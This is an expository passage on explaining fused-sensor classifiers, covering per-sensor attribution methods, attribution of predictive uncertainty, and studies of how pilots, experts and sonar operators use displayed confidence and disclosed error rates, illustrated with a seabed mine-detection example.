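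The decision tree had an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.94 for a naive Bayes classifier and 0.98 for a neural network. All three combined the decisions of the same five classifiers. Naive Bayes is easy to explain because it assumes that its inputs are independent, so each input's contribution to the result can be listed separately. But its probabilities may be unreliable, because two of the five inputs came from the same camera and three from the same radio data, and naive Bayes would probably count some of that evidence more than once. Neither the tree nor naive Bayes explains how any of the five classifiers reached its own decision.

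### Networks built to decompose

Engineers can also design a network so that its running total is visible. *MultiModN* (Swamy, Satayeva and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that processes its inputs one after another. It starts with a list of learned numbers, called the state, and the encoder for each input updates the state in turn. A decoder can turn the state into a probability at any point, including before the first input. These probabilities resemble the right-hand column of the ledger, which showed the probability of a mine after each sensor.

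Swamy and colleagues tested this on four kinds of data from hospital patients: chest X-rays, charts, demographic details and written notes on heart scans. For one patient who had neither of two heart conditions, the display began with a high probability of both, because the network's initial state reflected how common they were in the data. The display therefore showed the prior, as the ledger does. Across ten tasks in medicine, education and weather forecasting, the network was about as accurate as one that combined all the inputs at once.

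The network can also score a single input's importance by running only that input's encoder and subtracting the starting probability from the result. In the seabed example, this would give the sonar 34 points and the magnetometer 25, leaving about 20 of the 78 points unexplained. Those points are the joint part, which removal counted twice. The running total leaves no points unexplained, but it depends on the order of the inputs, which the standard version fixes in advance. Swamy and colleagues also expect that a fixed-size state would run out of room with many inputs.

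MultiModN skips the encoder for any missing input, so it needs no placeholder value. To see how much this matters, Swamy and colleagues deleted one kind of data from up to 80% of the patients with one diagnosis, then tested the networks on patients for whom the pattern was reversed. The ordinary network, which fills gaps with neutral values, scored 0.385, where 0.5 is chance, because it had learned that a gap was a sign of the diagnosis. MultiModN's score fell by only about 10%. Blanking out a sensor in an ordinary network may therefore add evidence instead of removing it, which could badly mislead engineers who use the removal method.

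### Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition

Most networks in use were not designed to have their output split by sensor. For these, Park and colleagues propose Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition (LMD), which splits a trained network's output into a part for each sensor and a part for the network's own constants. They tried it on networks that combine a camera with radar, lidar or both to map the vehicles around a car.

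1. In a first pass, engineers run the network on the actual data. At every activation function, they record the ratio of output to input. For ReLU, the ratio is 1 if the unit was on and 0 if it was off. They also record the variance that some layers use to rescale their values.
2. They then freeze the network. Each activation function becomes a multiplication by its recorded ratio, and the recorded variances stay fixed. Every step is now linear, so the output for a sum of inputs equals the sum of the outputs.
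3. In a second pass, they follow the camera data, the radar data and the constants through the frozen network separately. This gives

 original output = camera part + radar part + bias part

For the unit at the start of this section, the recorded ratio is 1, so the sonar part is 2, the magnetometer part is 3 and the bias part is −4, which add up to the output of 1. The parts also add up exactly to the output of a whole network, and computing them takes only two passes for any number of sensors.

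To test the separation, Park and colleagues replaced one sensor's data with data from an unrelated moment of driving. They then measured the correlation between each part and its original version, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation.

| Network | Sensor replaced | That sensor's part | The other sensor's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and radar | Radar | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Camera and radar | Camera | 0.15 | 1.00 |
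| Camera and lidar | Lidar | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Camera and lidar | Camera | 0.44 | 1.00 |

Park and colleagues take the right-hand column as evidence that LMD isolates each sensor's influence, but the 1.00 would hold for any network, however thoroughly it mixed its sensors. They froze the network on the original data and kept it frozen during the replacement, so the camera part was calculated from the camera data and the recorded ratios, without using the new radar data.

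A stricter test would record the ratios again after each replacement. In the example unit, suppose the magnetometer signal drops from 3 to 1. The sum is now −1, so the unit turns off and its ratio becomes 0. The sonar part falls from 2 to 0, although the sonar data hasn't changed.

The other column is a real test, since a sensor's part could have failed to respond to new data. Most of the correlations are low, but the camera's is 0.44, compared with 0.11 in the network without freezing. A likely reason is that the recorded ratios reflect the original scene and affect whatever passes through them.

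The same imprint appears in the bias part, which is the frozen network's output when both sensors are set to zero. Park and colleagues found that some of the vehicles are visible in it. The constants pass only through the units that the actual scene turned on, and the sensors together determined which units those were. The bias part therefore contains interactions between the sensors, and a supervisor would be wrong to read it as a counterpart of the prior in the ledger.

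She would also be wrong to treat the camera part as the output the network would produce from the camera data alone. In the example unit, the sonar part is 2, but the sonar data alone would have produced an output of zero. The sonar part describes what the sonar data contributed alongside the magnetometer data.

Park and colleagues also compared LMD with SHAP indirectly, by testing a combination of the two against SHAP alone. In the combination, SHAP divides the bias part between the camera and radar parts. When they replaced the radar data, the camera's share had a correlation with its original version of 0.94 under the combination and 0.69 under SHAP alone. When they replaced the camera data, the correlations for the radar's share were 0.89 and 0.67.

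A sensor's share of the probability can correctly change when only another sensor's data changes. In the seabed example, if the magnetometer had read "no metal", the sonar's Shapley share would have been 0.22 instead of 0.44 with the same sonar image, because the image raises the probability less when the other evidence is against a mine. The comparison assumes that a good method keeps the camera's share constant when the radar data changes, so SHAP's lower correlation may reflect real interactions as well as faults in the method.

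### Checking faithfulness

Here is what each method gives for the example unit, whose output is 1.

| Method | Sonar | Magnetometer | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing each sensor | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Running each sensor alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| LMD | 2 | 3 | −4 |
| LMD, bias part split between the sensors | −0.4 | 1.4 | 0 |

The last row uses one of several rules that Park and colleagues tried for sharing out the bias part. It counts the sonar against the output, although a stronger sonar signal would have raised the output. All five rows are arithmetically correct, so adding up exactly is not enough to make an explanation faithful in a useful sense. Engineers need to test whether it predicts how the network behaves.

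In a deletion test, researchers remove inputs in order of their claimed importance and check whether the probability falls faster than when inputs are removed in random order. The test needs a value to replace each removed input, so it has all the problems of explanation methods that remove inputs. It also favours explanations that use the same replacement value, and it can fail when sensors are redundant, because deleting an important input may not change the probability.

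Engineers can also scramble the network's learned weights and compute the explanation again. If the saliency map still highlights the moving vehicle, it probably reflects the image rather than what the network learned. This would be a good test for the Oakland maps because optical flow already makes moving vehicles stand out.

The strongest test uses a case with a known answer. Engineers could simulate sonar and magnetometer readings with likelihood ratios of 12 and 8, train a network on them, and confirm that its probabilities match the ledger. A method that divides the log-odds between the sensors should then return 10.8 decibans for the sonar and 9.0 for the magnetometer. Failure would be a good reason to reject the method, though a method that passes might still not work on real images.

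Comparing explanation methods can show that they disagree, but not which one is right. Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, applied five methods to the same models and the same students and found that they disagreed systematically. Expert educators found the explanations useful but disagreed about which to trust. Even if they had agreed, that wouldn't have shown which explanation was right, because an expert can judge whether a reason is sensible but not whether the network used it.

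Some of the output doesn't belong to any one sensor. In the scrap-metal example, the sonar and the magnetometer together are worth 5 decibans less than the sum of their separate weights, because they supply some of the same evidence. By convention, Shapley values subtract half of this overlap from each sensor's weight, and a ledger subtracts all of it from whichever sensor comes second. The combined effect can instead exceed the sum in networks with attention, a common design in which features from one sensor multiply features from another. If the camera supplies a 2 and the radar a 3, their product of 6 can't be credited to either alone. Park and colleagues put such products in the bias part and acknowledge that LMD can't fully assign them to one sensor.

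A display could list the joint part separately, as in "sonar +11, magnetometer +9, overlap −5". This would be accurate and short enough to read. With three sensors, however, there are three pairs and one trio to list, and the 20 units on the Tempe car form 190 pairs.

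## Explaining why a classifier is unsure

A display of "sonar +11, magnetometer +9, camera −3" explains why the classifier favours a mine, but not necessarily why it is unsure. The sensor that most supports an answer may also be the main source of uncertainty about it, so a supervisor who blames the camera for the uncertainty because it has the only negative entry may be mistaken.

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man, with an uncertainty of 0.916. The paper's method attributed 0.48 of this uncertainty to the entry "smoker: yes", which presumably also contributed heavily to the prediction. An oncologist who saw the result pointed out that a doctor must know how much the man smokes, not just whether he does. An attribution of the prediction alone would have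 shown that smoking counted towards cancer, but not that the entry made the network unsure.

### Which sensor made the classifier unsure

Entropy is a common measure of how unsure a classifier is. If p is the probability of a mine and there are two classes, then

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 0 when the classifier is certain and 1 bit when p is 50%. Here is the original ledger again, with the entropy after each reading (changes calculated before rounding).

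| After this entry | Probability of a mine | Entropy, in bits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5% | 0.29 | |
| Sonar | 39% | 0.96 | +0.68 |
| Magnetometer | 83% | 0.65 | −0.32 |
| Camera | 72% | 0.86 | +0.21 |

Before any readings, the classifier was fairly sure that the object was harmless. The sonar provides the strongest evidence for a mine, so it increases the classifier's uncertainty, measured as entropy, more than any other sensor does.

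These changes depend on the order of the sensors. Watson and colleagues (2023) therefore applied Shapley values, which average over all orders, to entropy and other measures of uncertainty. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, object that Shapley values usually can't be computed exactly when there are many inputs. This is a serious problem for the pixels of an image, but not for three sensors, which form only eight groups.

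| | Sonar | Magnetometer | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for a mine, in decibans | +10.8 | +9.0 | −3.0 |
| Shapley value of the entropy, in bits | +0.36 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| Fall in entropy if the sensor is removed, in bits | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The Shapley values attribute most of the doubt to the sonar and almost none to the camera, whereas removing one sensor at a time ranks the camera as the largest source of doubt. Both results are correct because the methods make different comparisons. Shapley values explain why the classifier is less sure than it was before the readings, while removal shows how sure it would be without one sensor's reading.

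A fall in entropy isn't always an improvement, either. Removing the camera or the sonar would make the classifier more confident, but the probability of a mine would rise to 83% without the camera and drop to 17% without the sonar. If the object is a mine, removing the sonar would therefore make the classifier more confident in the wrong answer.

### Noisy readings and unfamiliar objects

Entropy doesn't show whether a classifier is unsure because a photograph is blurred or because it shows something unfamiliar. Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from noisy or ambiguous data, and epistemic when it comes from what the model hasn't learned. To separate the two, engineers can train an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different starting weights. The entropy of the networks' average prediction is the total uncertainty. The average of their individual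 entropies is the aleatoric part, and the difference between these two values is the epistemic part.

| Photograph | Four networks' probabilities of a mine | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sharp, but strange | 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

A supervisor would see a 50% probability in both cases, but mostly aleatoric doubt calls for another look, while mostly epistemic doubt calls for an expert's opinion instead of the classifier's. (Textbooks often call aleatoric doubt irreducible, but this is true only for the readings the classifier already has.)

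A high epistemic part is a good reason for caution, but a low one is only weak evidence that the label is correct. If the engineers left scrap metal out of the training data, all four networks might confidently label an anchor a mine, and their agreement would make the epistemic part nearly zero.

Engineers can also attribute either part of the uncertainty to the inputs. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a set of cat and dog photographs, in which the method attributes a network's uncertainty to a leash and a human hand. It's easy to see how these could confuse a network, and a person can quickly discount them.

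### Changing the input until the classifier is sure

CLUE, which Antorán and colleagues published in 2021, explains a classifier's uncertainty with a counterfactual, a slightly altered input that the classifier would be sure about.

1. Engineers train a generative model, which turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic image.
2. They find a latent code that reproduces the photograph.
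3. They adjust the code to make the classifier surer while keeping the image similar. This means minimising

 uncertainty about the new image + λ × distance from the original image

 where λ sets how much similarity matters.
4. They compare the new image with the original. The differences indicate what made the classifier unsure.

If the object is half buried, the altered image might show a complete cylinder. The supervisor would learn that the buried end matters, and could send a vehicle to clear the sand.

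The generative model made up the altered image, so she mustn't treat it as evidence of what the sand conceals. Bley and colleagues say that people can interpret these images well, but warn that biases in the generative model can affect the explanation. For instance, a model trained on many mines and few drums would probably complete the shape as a mine. With fused sensors, engineers who alter only the photograph may pair it with a sonar image that the same object could not produce, so the generative model would have to cover all the instruments together.

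CLUE's altered image also doesn't show how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's uncertainty. Subtracting the altered image from the original gives a rough estimate, but Perez and colleagues report that attributions made this way did poorly on standard tests of saliency maps.

### Adding up doubt along a path

Perez and colleagues also use a similar image that the classifier is sure about, but they use it as the start of a path.

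1. They search for an image that resembles the original as closely as possible, has the same most probable class, and has almost no entropy.
2. They move gradually from this image's latent code to the original's, turning each code along the way into an image. A short final stretch corrects for any difference between the generated image and the real one.
3. At each small step, they multiply the change in each pixel by the slope of the entropy with respect to that pixel.
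4. They add up these products for each pixel. As a formula,

 share of pixel i = ∫ (∂H/∂xᵢ) (dxᵢ/dα) dα

 where α runs from 0 at the start of the path to 1 at the end.

Because the entropy starts near zero, the pixels' shares add up to approximately all of the classifier's entropy.

Integrated gradients, an older method, usually starts from a black image and follows a straight line to the input image. Most images on that line look unlike anything in the training data, which makes the attributions noisy. Pixels that are black in the input get no attribution because they never change along the line.

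The starting point also matters when attributing doubt to sensors. In the ledger, the entropy depends only on the total number of decibans, so a straight path from the prior divides the added entropy in proportion to the sensors' entries, giving 0.37 bits to the sonar, 0.31 to the magnetometer and −0.10 to the camera. These proportions are the same as in the attribution of the answer, so they add no new information.

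The path could instead start from a similar object that the classifier is sure is a mine. This object has the same sonar and magnetometer readings, but its photograph is 100 times more probable for a mine than for a harmless object, so the classifier gives it a 99.8% probability of being a mine. Only the photograph changes along this path, so the explanation attributes the whole 0.84-bit increase in uncertainty to the camera and none to the other sensors. This shows the supervisor why the classifier isn't surer that the object is a mine. It can't show her what would make the classifier sure that the object is harmless, because the path must start from an object in the class that the classifier already favours.

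Perez and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, clothing and faces, and report that it outperformed CLUE and adaptations of several ordinary attribution methods. They blurred the pixels with the largest shares and measured how fast the entropy fell, so their tests have the same difficulties as the deletion tests described earlier. They also used only one image at a time.

### Disagreement about pairs of sensors

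Bley and colleagues measure uncertainty as the variance of the outputs of an ensemble of networks. They compute an ordinary attribution for each network, which gives each input a share of that network's output. They then compute the covariance of these attributions, which measures how much the shares of two inputs vary together across networks.

Suppose three networks attribute their log-odds to the sensors as follows, in decibans, with a rounded prior of −13.

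| | Sonar | Magnetometer | Camera | Total with prior | Probability of a mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | +5 | +12 | −3 | +1 | 56% |
| Network 2 | +11 | +9 | −3 | +4 | 72% |
| Network 3 | +17 | +6 | −3 | +7 | 83% |
| Variance | 24 | 6 | 0 | 6 | |

On average, the sonar gives the most support to "mine", and the three networks also disagree most about the sonar. The camera opposes "mine", but all three networks treat its photograph the same way, so it adds nothing to the disagreement that makes the ensemble unsure.

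The sensors' variances add up to 30, but the total has a variance of only 6. The difference is due to the sonar and the magnetometer together. Networks that give the sonar more weight give the magnetometer less, so their covariance is −12. The variance formula counts each pair twice, and 24 + 6 − 2 × 12 = 6. In general,

variance of the output = sum of the covariances over all ordered pairs of inputs

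where an input paired with itself contributes its own variance. This holds exactly if each network's shares add up to its output, apart from a constant such as the prior.

Most displays have room for only one number per sensor, and Bley and colleagues consider two ways to calculate it. Keeping only the variances gives 24 for the sonar and 6 for the magnetometer. Also dividing each joint part equally between its two sensors gives 12 and −6, so the magnetometer appears to add doubt on one display and remove it on the other. A separate entry for the pair would avoid this contradiction, and could show engineers that the networks haven't learned how to divide the credit between two sensors that often agree.

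The method works for any ensemble whose uncertainty is a variance, but it explains only disagreement among the ensemble's members. If every network gave a probability of 50%, the variance would be zero and there would be nothing to attribute. Most of the tests used tabular data to predict a number, such as house prices, wine quality or demand for hired bicycles.

### Interval widths and reconstruction errors

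A wide conformal interval is another sign of uncertainty. In *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025) divide the interval's width among the inputs. They train a separate model on every possible subset of the inputs, compute an interval from each model, and calculate each input's share by applying Shapley values to the widths.

This works for predictions of a number rather than a class. Suppose the task is to estimate how deeply the object is buried. The interval is 80 cm wide with no sensors, 40 cm with the sonar alone, 60 cm with the magnetometer alone and 30 cm with both. The sonar narrows the interval by 40 cm when added first and by 30 cm when added second, so its Shapley value is the average change, −35 cm. The magnetometer's is −15 cm.

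Il Idrissi and colleagues also try a second method, which divides the joint effects among the inputs in proportion to what each contributes alone. They advise looking more closely at cases where the two methods rank the inputs differently.

The simplest conformal intervals have the same width for every object, so their attributions can't explain why the current object is unusually doubtful. Other conformal intervals adapt their width to the object. In both cases, the shares describe how much information the inputs contain, not how one network uses them, because each group of inputs has its own model. To limit the number of models, Il Idrissi and colleagues sample some of the possible orders of the inputs.

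Wang, Duell and colleagues' method, egRUE, needs only one network with an extra part. The network compresses the inputs into a few features and predicts the class from them, and the extra part tries to rebuild the inputs from the same features. It should rebuild familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. Each input's share of the uncertainty is

share = error in rebuilding the input × the input's share of the prediction

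and the total uncertainty is the sum of these shares. Suppose the errors for the sonar, magnetometer and camera are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9, and their shares of the prediction are 60%, 30% and 10%. The uncertainty shares are then 0.12, 0.03 and 0.09. The photograph is by far the strangest input, yet the sonar gets the largest share because the network relies on it more. An input that had no effect on the prediction would get zero, however strange it was.

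This method is best suited to epistemic doubt. A sonar image that is familiar but equally common among mines and rocks would be easy to rebuild, so the method would give it low uncertainty. Wang and colleagues prove that a network's error can't be large when this uncertainty is small, but their proof assumes linear layers that can be run backwards, which practical classifiers don't have. On images of blood cells, egRUE scored 0.93 for telling right predictions from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. Half of those test images came from a different collection, so the score may partly reflect how well it detects a change of source.

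### Noise in the sensors

Engineers often know roughly how noisy an instrument is. In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021; the lead author is a different Wang) use this knowledge to estimate how uncertain an attribution is. They generate many slightly different versions of a reading, compute an attribution for each and report how much the attributions vary.

In the ledger, this might change the sonar's entry to +10.8 ± 4 and the magnetometer's to +9.0 ± 3. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, so the total is +4.0 ± 5. The probability of a mine then ranges from 44% to 89%, and the supervisor can see that a cleaner sonar reading would help most.

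Some people find uncertainty uncomfortable or ignore it, so Wang, Zhang and Lim also tried suppressing it. LIME, a common attribution method, fits a simple weighted sum to the network's behaviour near the current case. They add a penalty,

penalty = λ × sum over inputs of (noise in the input × weight of the input)²

which shifts weight from noisy inputs to cleaner ones. When a system rated a wine from its chemistry, for example, suppression cut the contribution of a noisy alcohol reading from +2.5 to +1.3 and raised that of the sulphites from +0.9 to +1.4.

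However, this changes only the explanation, and the network still relies on the alcohol reading as much as before. On the ship, suppression would make a noisy sonar seem less important just when the supervisor most needs to know that the classifier depends on it. Wang, Zhang and Lim acknowledge the discrepancy and describe a more faithful alternative that applies the penalty to the network itself, but this requires retraining.

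They interviewed 12 people who used these explanations to judge wines. One already knew that the total score had an uncertainty of ±1.9, but became less sure after seeing that same uncertainty broken down by entry. Another believed that a wine's low vinegar taint should count in its favour. Because the system gave it −0.1 ± 1.0, she could use the margin to add a point to her estimate, keeping her opinion while feeling that the system agreed.

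In a larger experiment, 131 people recruited online each used two versions of the system, with 15 wines per version. For each wine, they estimated a quality score and decided whether to accept it. With an ordinary attribution, they made 12.6 correct decisions on average. When they saw the noise in the attribution, they averaged 12.0, which was not reliably different, and took three seconds longer per wine. Suppression gave an average of 13.9 and raised trust in the system from just above "slightly agree" to almost "agree". When shown the noise, people who tolerated uncertainty less well moved 3.6 points away from the system's score on average, compared with 2.1 for the others.

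The gain from suppression doesn't show that people judged the wines better, because the system was on the right side of the threshold for every wine and anyone who copied it would have made 15 correct decisions. An explanation could raise the number of correct decisions just by making people more willing to agree with the system, which would be a change in response bias (c). The experiment also can't show overreliance, because it contained no wrong predictions.

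### Blood cells and news claims

Wang and colleagues included wrong predictions when they tested egRUE's explanations with five medical experts. Each expert classified nine blood cells from microscope images. The network was right about three cells, with low uncertainty. It was wrong about the other six, with high uncertainty for three and low uncertainty for the rest. The experts saw the image, the prediction and the uncertainty score, and rated how much they agreed. They then saw a map of the parts of the image that caused the uncertainty, and reported whether their confidence in the prediction had changed.

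Before they saw the maps, the experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent overreliance. But half of the 30 responses concerned predictions with a low uncertainty score, where agreeing was a reasonable use of the score, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 12 agreements were in that half.

The maps tended to raise the experts' confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. When the network was wrong but its uncertainty was low, the effect was mixed, and confidence rose in four responses. All four experts explained that the map highlighted the features they had been unsure about themselves. A danger of explaining uncertainty is that a supervisor may see that the classifier is unsure about the same half-buried edge as she is, conclude that it reasons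 well, and trust its wrong answer more.

The study had no comparison group and reports no significance tests. The experts said their confidence changed, but Wang and colleagues didn't ask them to classify the cell again, so the study doesn't show whether any of the 12 agreements would have changed.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations of doubt with explanations of the answer in a much larger experiment. Its 208 participants assessed the output of a language model that judged claims true or false. The explanations of doubt came from a second method, CLUE, which does not use altered images. CLUE is part of a line of work on fact-checking that Sun (2026) brings together in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. The method first finds passages in the claim and the evidence that agree or conflict and that affect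 the model's certainty, then instructs the model to describe their effect in words. An equivalent for the seabed might be "the magnetometer reading conflicts with the photograph, which lowers the certainty of a mine".

One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model judged this false, with only 31% certainty. According to the explanation, the model was more certain because a headline denied that a professor had said this, but less certain because the words quoted in the headline matched the claim. Unlike the 31% figure alone, the explanation lets a reader see that part of the doubt came from reading a quotation out of context, and dismiss that part.

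Each participant assessed eight claims. The model's verdict was correct for half of them, and its certainty was high for half. Everyone saw the verdict and the certainty and could open two evidence documents. One group also saw an explanation of the certainty, another saw an explanation of the verdict, and the third saw no explanation. Participants chose to use the model's verdict or do more research. The last two columns below are approximate because they are calculated from the groups' overall percentages.

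| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of the certainty | 71% | 32% | 1.03 | −0.05 |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| None | 73% | 36% | 0.98 | −0.12 |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the classifier's verdict, and they were almost equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Explaining the doubt may have made people slightly more cautious than explaining the verdict, but the difference was small and could be due to chance. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one.

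Participants nevertheless rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none, at 3.8 and 3.9 out of 5 compared with 3.3. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened all the evidence documents, but only 55 to 57% did with one. They apparently used the explanations in place of some of the reading and decided about as well. Several found the explanations of certainty contradictory or confusing, even though Warren and colleagues had edited the text for consistency.

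Access to the evidence probably explains much of this result. A person who can read two short documents can check the model's verdict directly and has little need for an explanation of its uncertainty. A supervisor can check a clear photograph in a similar way, but she may understand little of a sonar or magnetometer reading without training, so an explanation might matter more there. None of these experiments tested that possibility, because they used microscope images, wine chemistry and written claims instead of fused sensor data.

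## How supervisors use a displayed confidence level

Detecting ice on an aircraft in flight takes several sensors. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots a neural-network aid for detecting and responding to ice. Some pilots knew only how often the aid was right overall, while others also saw its continually updated confidence level. Pilots who saw the updates had fewer stalls, which are sudden losses of lift from the wings or the tail.

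### The icing aid

The aid seems to have come from a research programme that Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*. Of 386 regional airline pilots who answered the programme's survey, 93% said they detect ice mainly by looking for it, although they can't see the tail. The thickness of the ice also doesn't show how much it has changed the way the aircraft flies. Bragg and colleagues therefore treat the whole aircraft as an ice sensor. Instruments measure its speed, angle to the airflow, rotation, engine power and control positions, and the turning force on the hinges of the wing and tail control surfaces. A neural network combines these measurements with estimates of how the aircraft responds to its controls, and outputs a figure for how severe the icing is. At the time, Bragg and colleagues had not yet added conventional ice probes.

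In simulated flights, only 0.31% of the network's estimates were off by more than 1% of the difference between a clean and an iced aircraft. This accuracy depended mainly on the hinge measurements, which Bragg and colleagues warn may be less accurate in practice. Long waves in the atmosphere can also be mistaken for ice, since they can slow an aircraft in much the same way.

An earlier simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder, summarised by Bragg and colleagues, found that an inaccurate aid can make pilots stall more often than having no aid. Its 27 commercial pilots flew 20 approaches each. Some had no aid, some had one that showed where the ice was, and some had one that recommended a response. The aids were right 70% of the time. In one comparison, pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. If those rates applied to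 every approach, pilots using an aid that was right 70% of the time would stall on 39% of approaches, so they would be better off without it. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time just to match the 30% stall rate without one. Wrong advice about icing is especially dangerous because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite movements of the controls.

In McGuirl and Sarter's experiment, 30 instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. According to *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012), one group knew only that the aid was right 70% of the time, while the other saw its confidence in the current case and in the four before it. The group with only the overall figure made twice as many errors on the main task and followed wrong advice more often, especially when the workload was high. Pilots who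 saw the aid's confidence followed its advice less often when that confidence was low.

Pilots who saw the aid's confidence level also estimated its accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if that response didn't work. A confidence level may therefore help even after a pilot has acted on the aid's advice. If the aircraft doesn't recover, a pilot who remembers that the aid's confidence was low has good reason to suspect that the ice is somewhere other than where the aid indicated.

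The pilots also had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which happened once per session, and every pilot missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display didn't demand extra attention. But Price points out that because every pilot missed the failure, the result can't show whether one display demands more attention than another.

The updated display showed recent history as well as current confidence, and the experiment can't separate their effects. McGuirl and Sarter also define system confidence as "an accurate system-generated prediction of its own accuracy", so the pilots had a display they could trust. With an overconfident network, like several of those described earlier, the pilots might have followed wrong advice more often.

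### General error rates and confidence in one case

An invented example shows why the updated figure has an advantage. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier sorts 100 objects into mines, scrap and rocks, gets 70 right, and shows one of two confidence levels.

| Displayed confidence | Classifications | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| 40% | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 30 |

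A supervisor who knows only that the classifier is right 70% of the time has the same figure for every object. That figure can change how readily she accepts classifications (her response bias, c), but it can't help her tell the right ones from the wrong ones. If she sees a confidence level for each classification and accepts only those marked 90%, she accepts 54 of the 70 right ones and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. Her sensitivity (d′) is then 1.59, even if she knows nothing about mines.

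This rule also discards 16 classifications that were right. With three classes, a class with a 40% probability may still be the most probable, so rejecting it helps only if the supervisor has an alternative that is right more than 40% of the time, such as her own judgement or another pass with the sonar. Low confidence is a reason to look again if there is time, but not to assume that a different class is correct.

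Even an exact warning about a system's weakness may not help people who can't tell which cases the weakness affects. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, tested aids that help soldiers avoid shooting their own side, with participants playing infantry soldiers in a simulation. In the first experiment, 24 people used either a rifle-mounted device that lights up when aimed at a friend or a hand-held display of friendly positions. With either aid, they shot more of the enemies and fewer of the friends than they did unaided.

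In the second experiment, another 24 people used the hand-held display, but for part of the time it lagged ten seconds behind the friends' movements. They shot significantly more friends when it lagged, whether or not they knew about the delay. The warning about the delay was accurate, but it didn't show which positions were out of date. The display would still be right for a friend who had stood still for ten seconds but wrong for one who had been running. A circle around each friend that grew with the time since the last update might have helped more.

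### A sonar task with a disclosed false-alarm rate

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested a general warning on a task much closer to the seabed example. Seventy people from a university looked at sonar images of the sea floor, half of which contained a digitally inserted mine. Participants clicked on the mine or on a box labelled "no mine". In two blocks of 100 images each, a recognition program drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. The program classified 83% of the images correctly in both blocks, but its errors differed between them.

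| Program's setting | False alarms, in 50 images without a mine | Missed mines, of 50 | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low false-alarm rate | 6 | 11 | 39 of 45 (87%) |
| High false-alarm rate | 12 | 5 | 45 of 57 (79%) |

Before each of these blocks, Knocton and colleagues told half of the participants the program's false-alarm rate. The informed participants trusted the program more, and their response bias stayed about the same, at 1.12 with the low rate and 1.09 with the high rate. A lower value means a stronger tendency to report a mine. The uninformed participants' bias fell from 1.12 to 1.01, so they reported mines more readily when the program did. Knocton and colleagues consider this undesirable because mines were no more common in the high-rate block.

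Disclosure didn't significantly improve participants' ability to tell images with a mine from images without one, which is unsurprising, since a false-alarm rate of 24% is the same for every rectangle. The rate could still have helped them decide how much weight to give the program against their own view of the image, but there is little sign that they combined the two well. A person and a program that make partly different mistakes should be able to do better together than either does alone. Participants were right about 81 to 82% of the images with the program, compared with 84% in their second block without it, and the program alone would have scored 83%.

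The wording of the disclosure may have made it less useful. The script said to expect a false alarm on 24% of "the trials", but 24% was the rate among images without a mine. These were half of the images, so the program gave a false alarm on 12% of all trials. Participants who took the script literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as there were.

### Which error rate to disclose

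*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) argues that studies of disclosed error rates disagree partly because they disclose different figures. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 objects on the seabed, 50 of which are mines, and raises an alarm for 45 of the mines and 95 of the harmless objects.

| Figure | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success | Share of all classifications that are right | 900/1,000 | 90% |
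| Hit rate | Share of mines that set off the alarm | 45/50 | 90% |
| Correct rejection rate | Share of harmless objects that don't | 855/950 | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alarms that are mines | 45/140 | 32% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of objects without an alarm that are harmless | 855/860 | 99.4% |

When the alarm sounds, the supervisor needs to know that 32% of alarms are caused by mines. To calculate this from the hit rate and the correct rejection rate, she would have to know how common mines are and apply Bayes' theorem. People often neglect the prior probability in such problems, as most participants in Alvarez-Melis and colleagues' study did when they read an itemized list of evidence.

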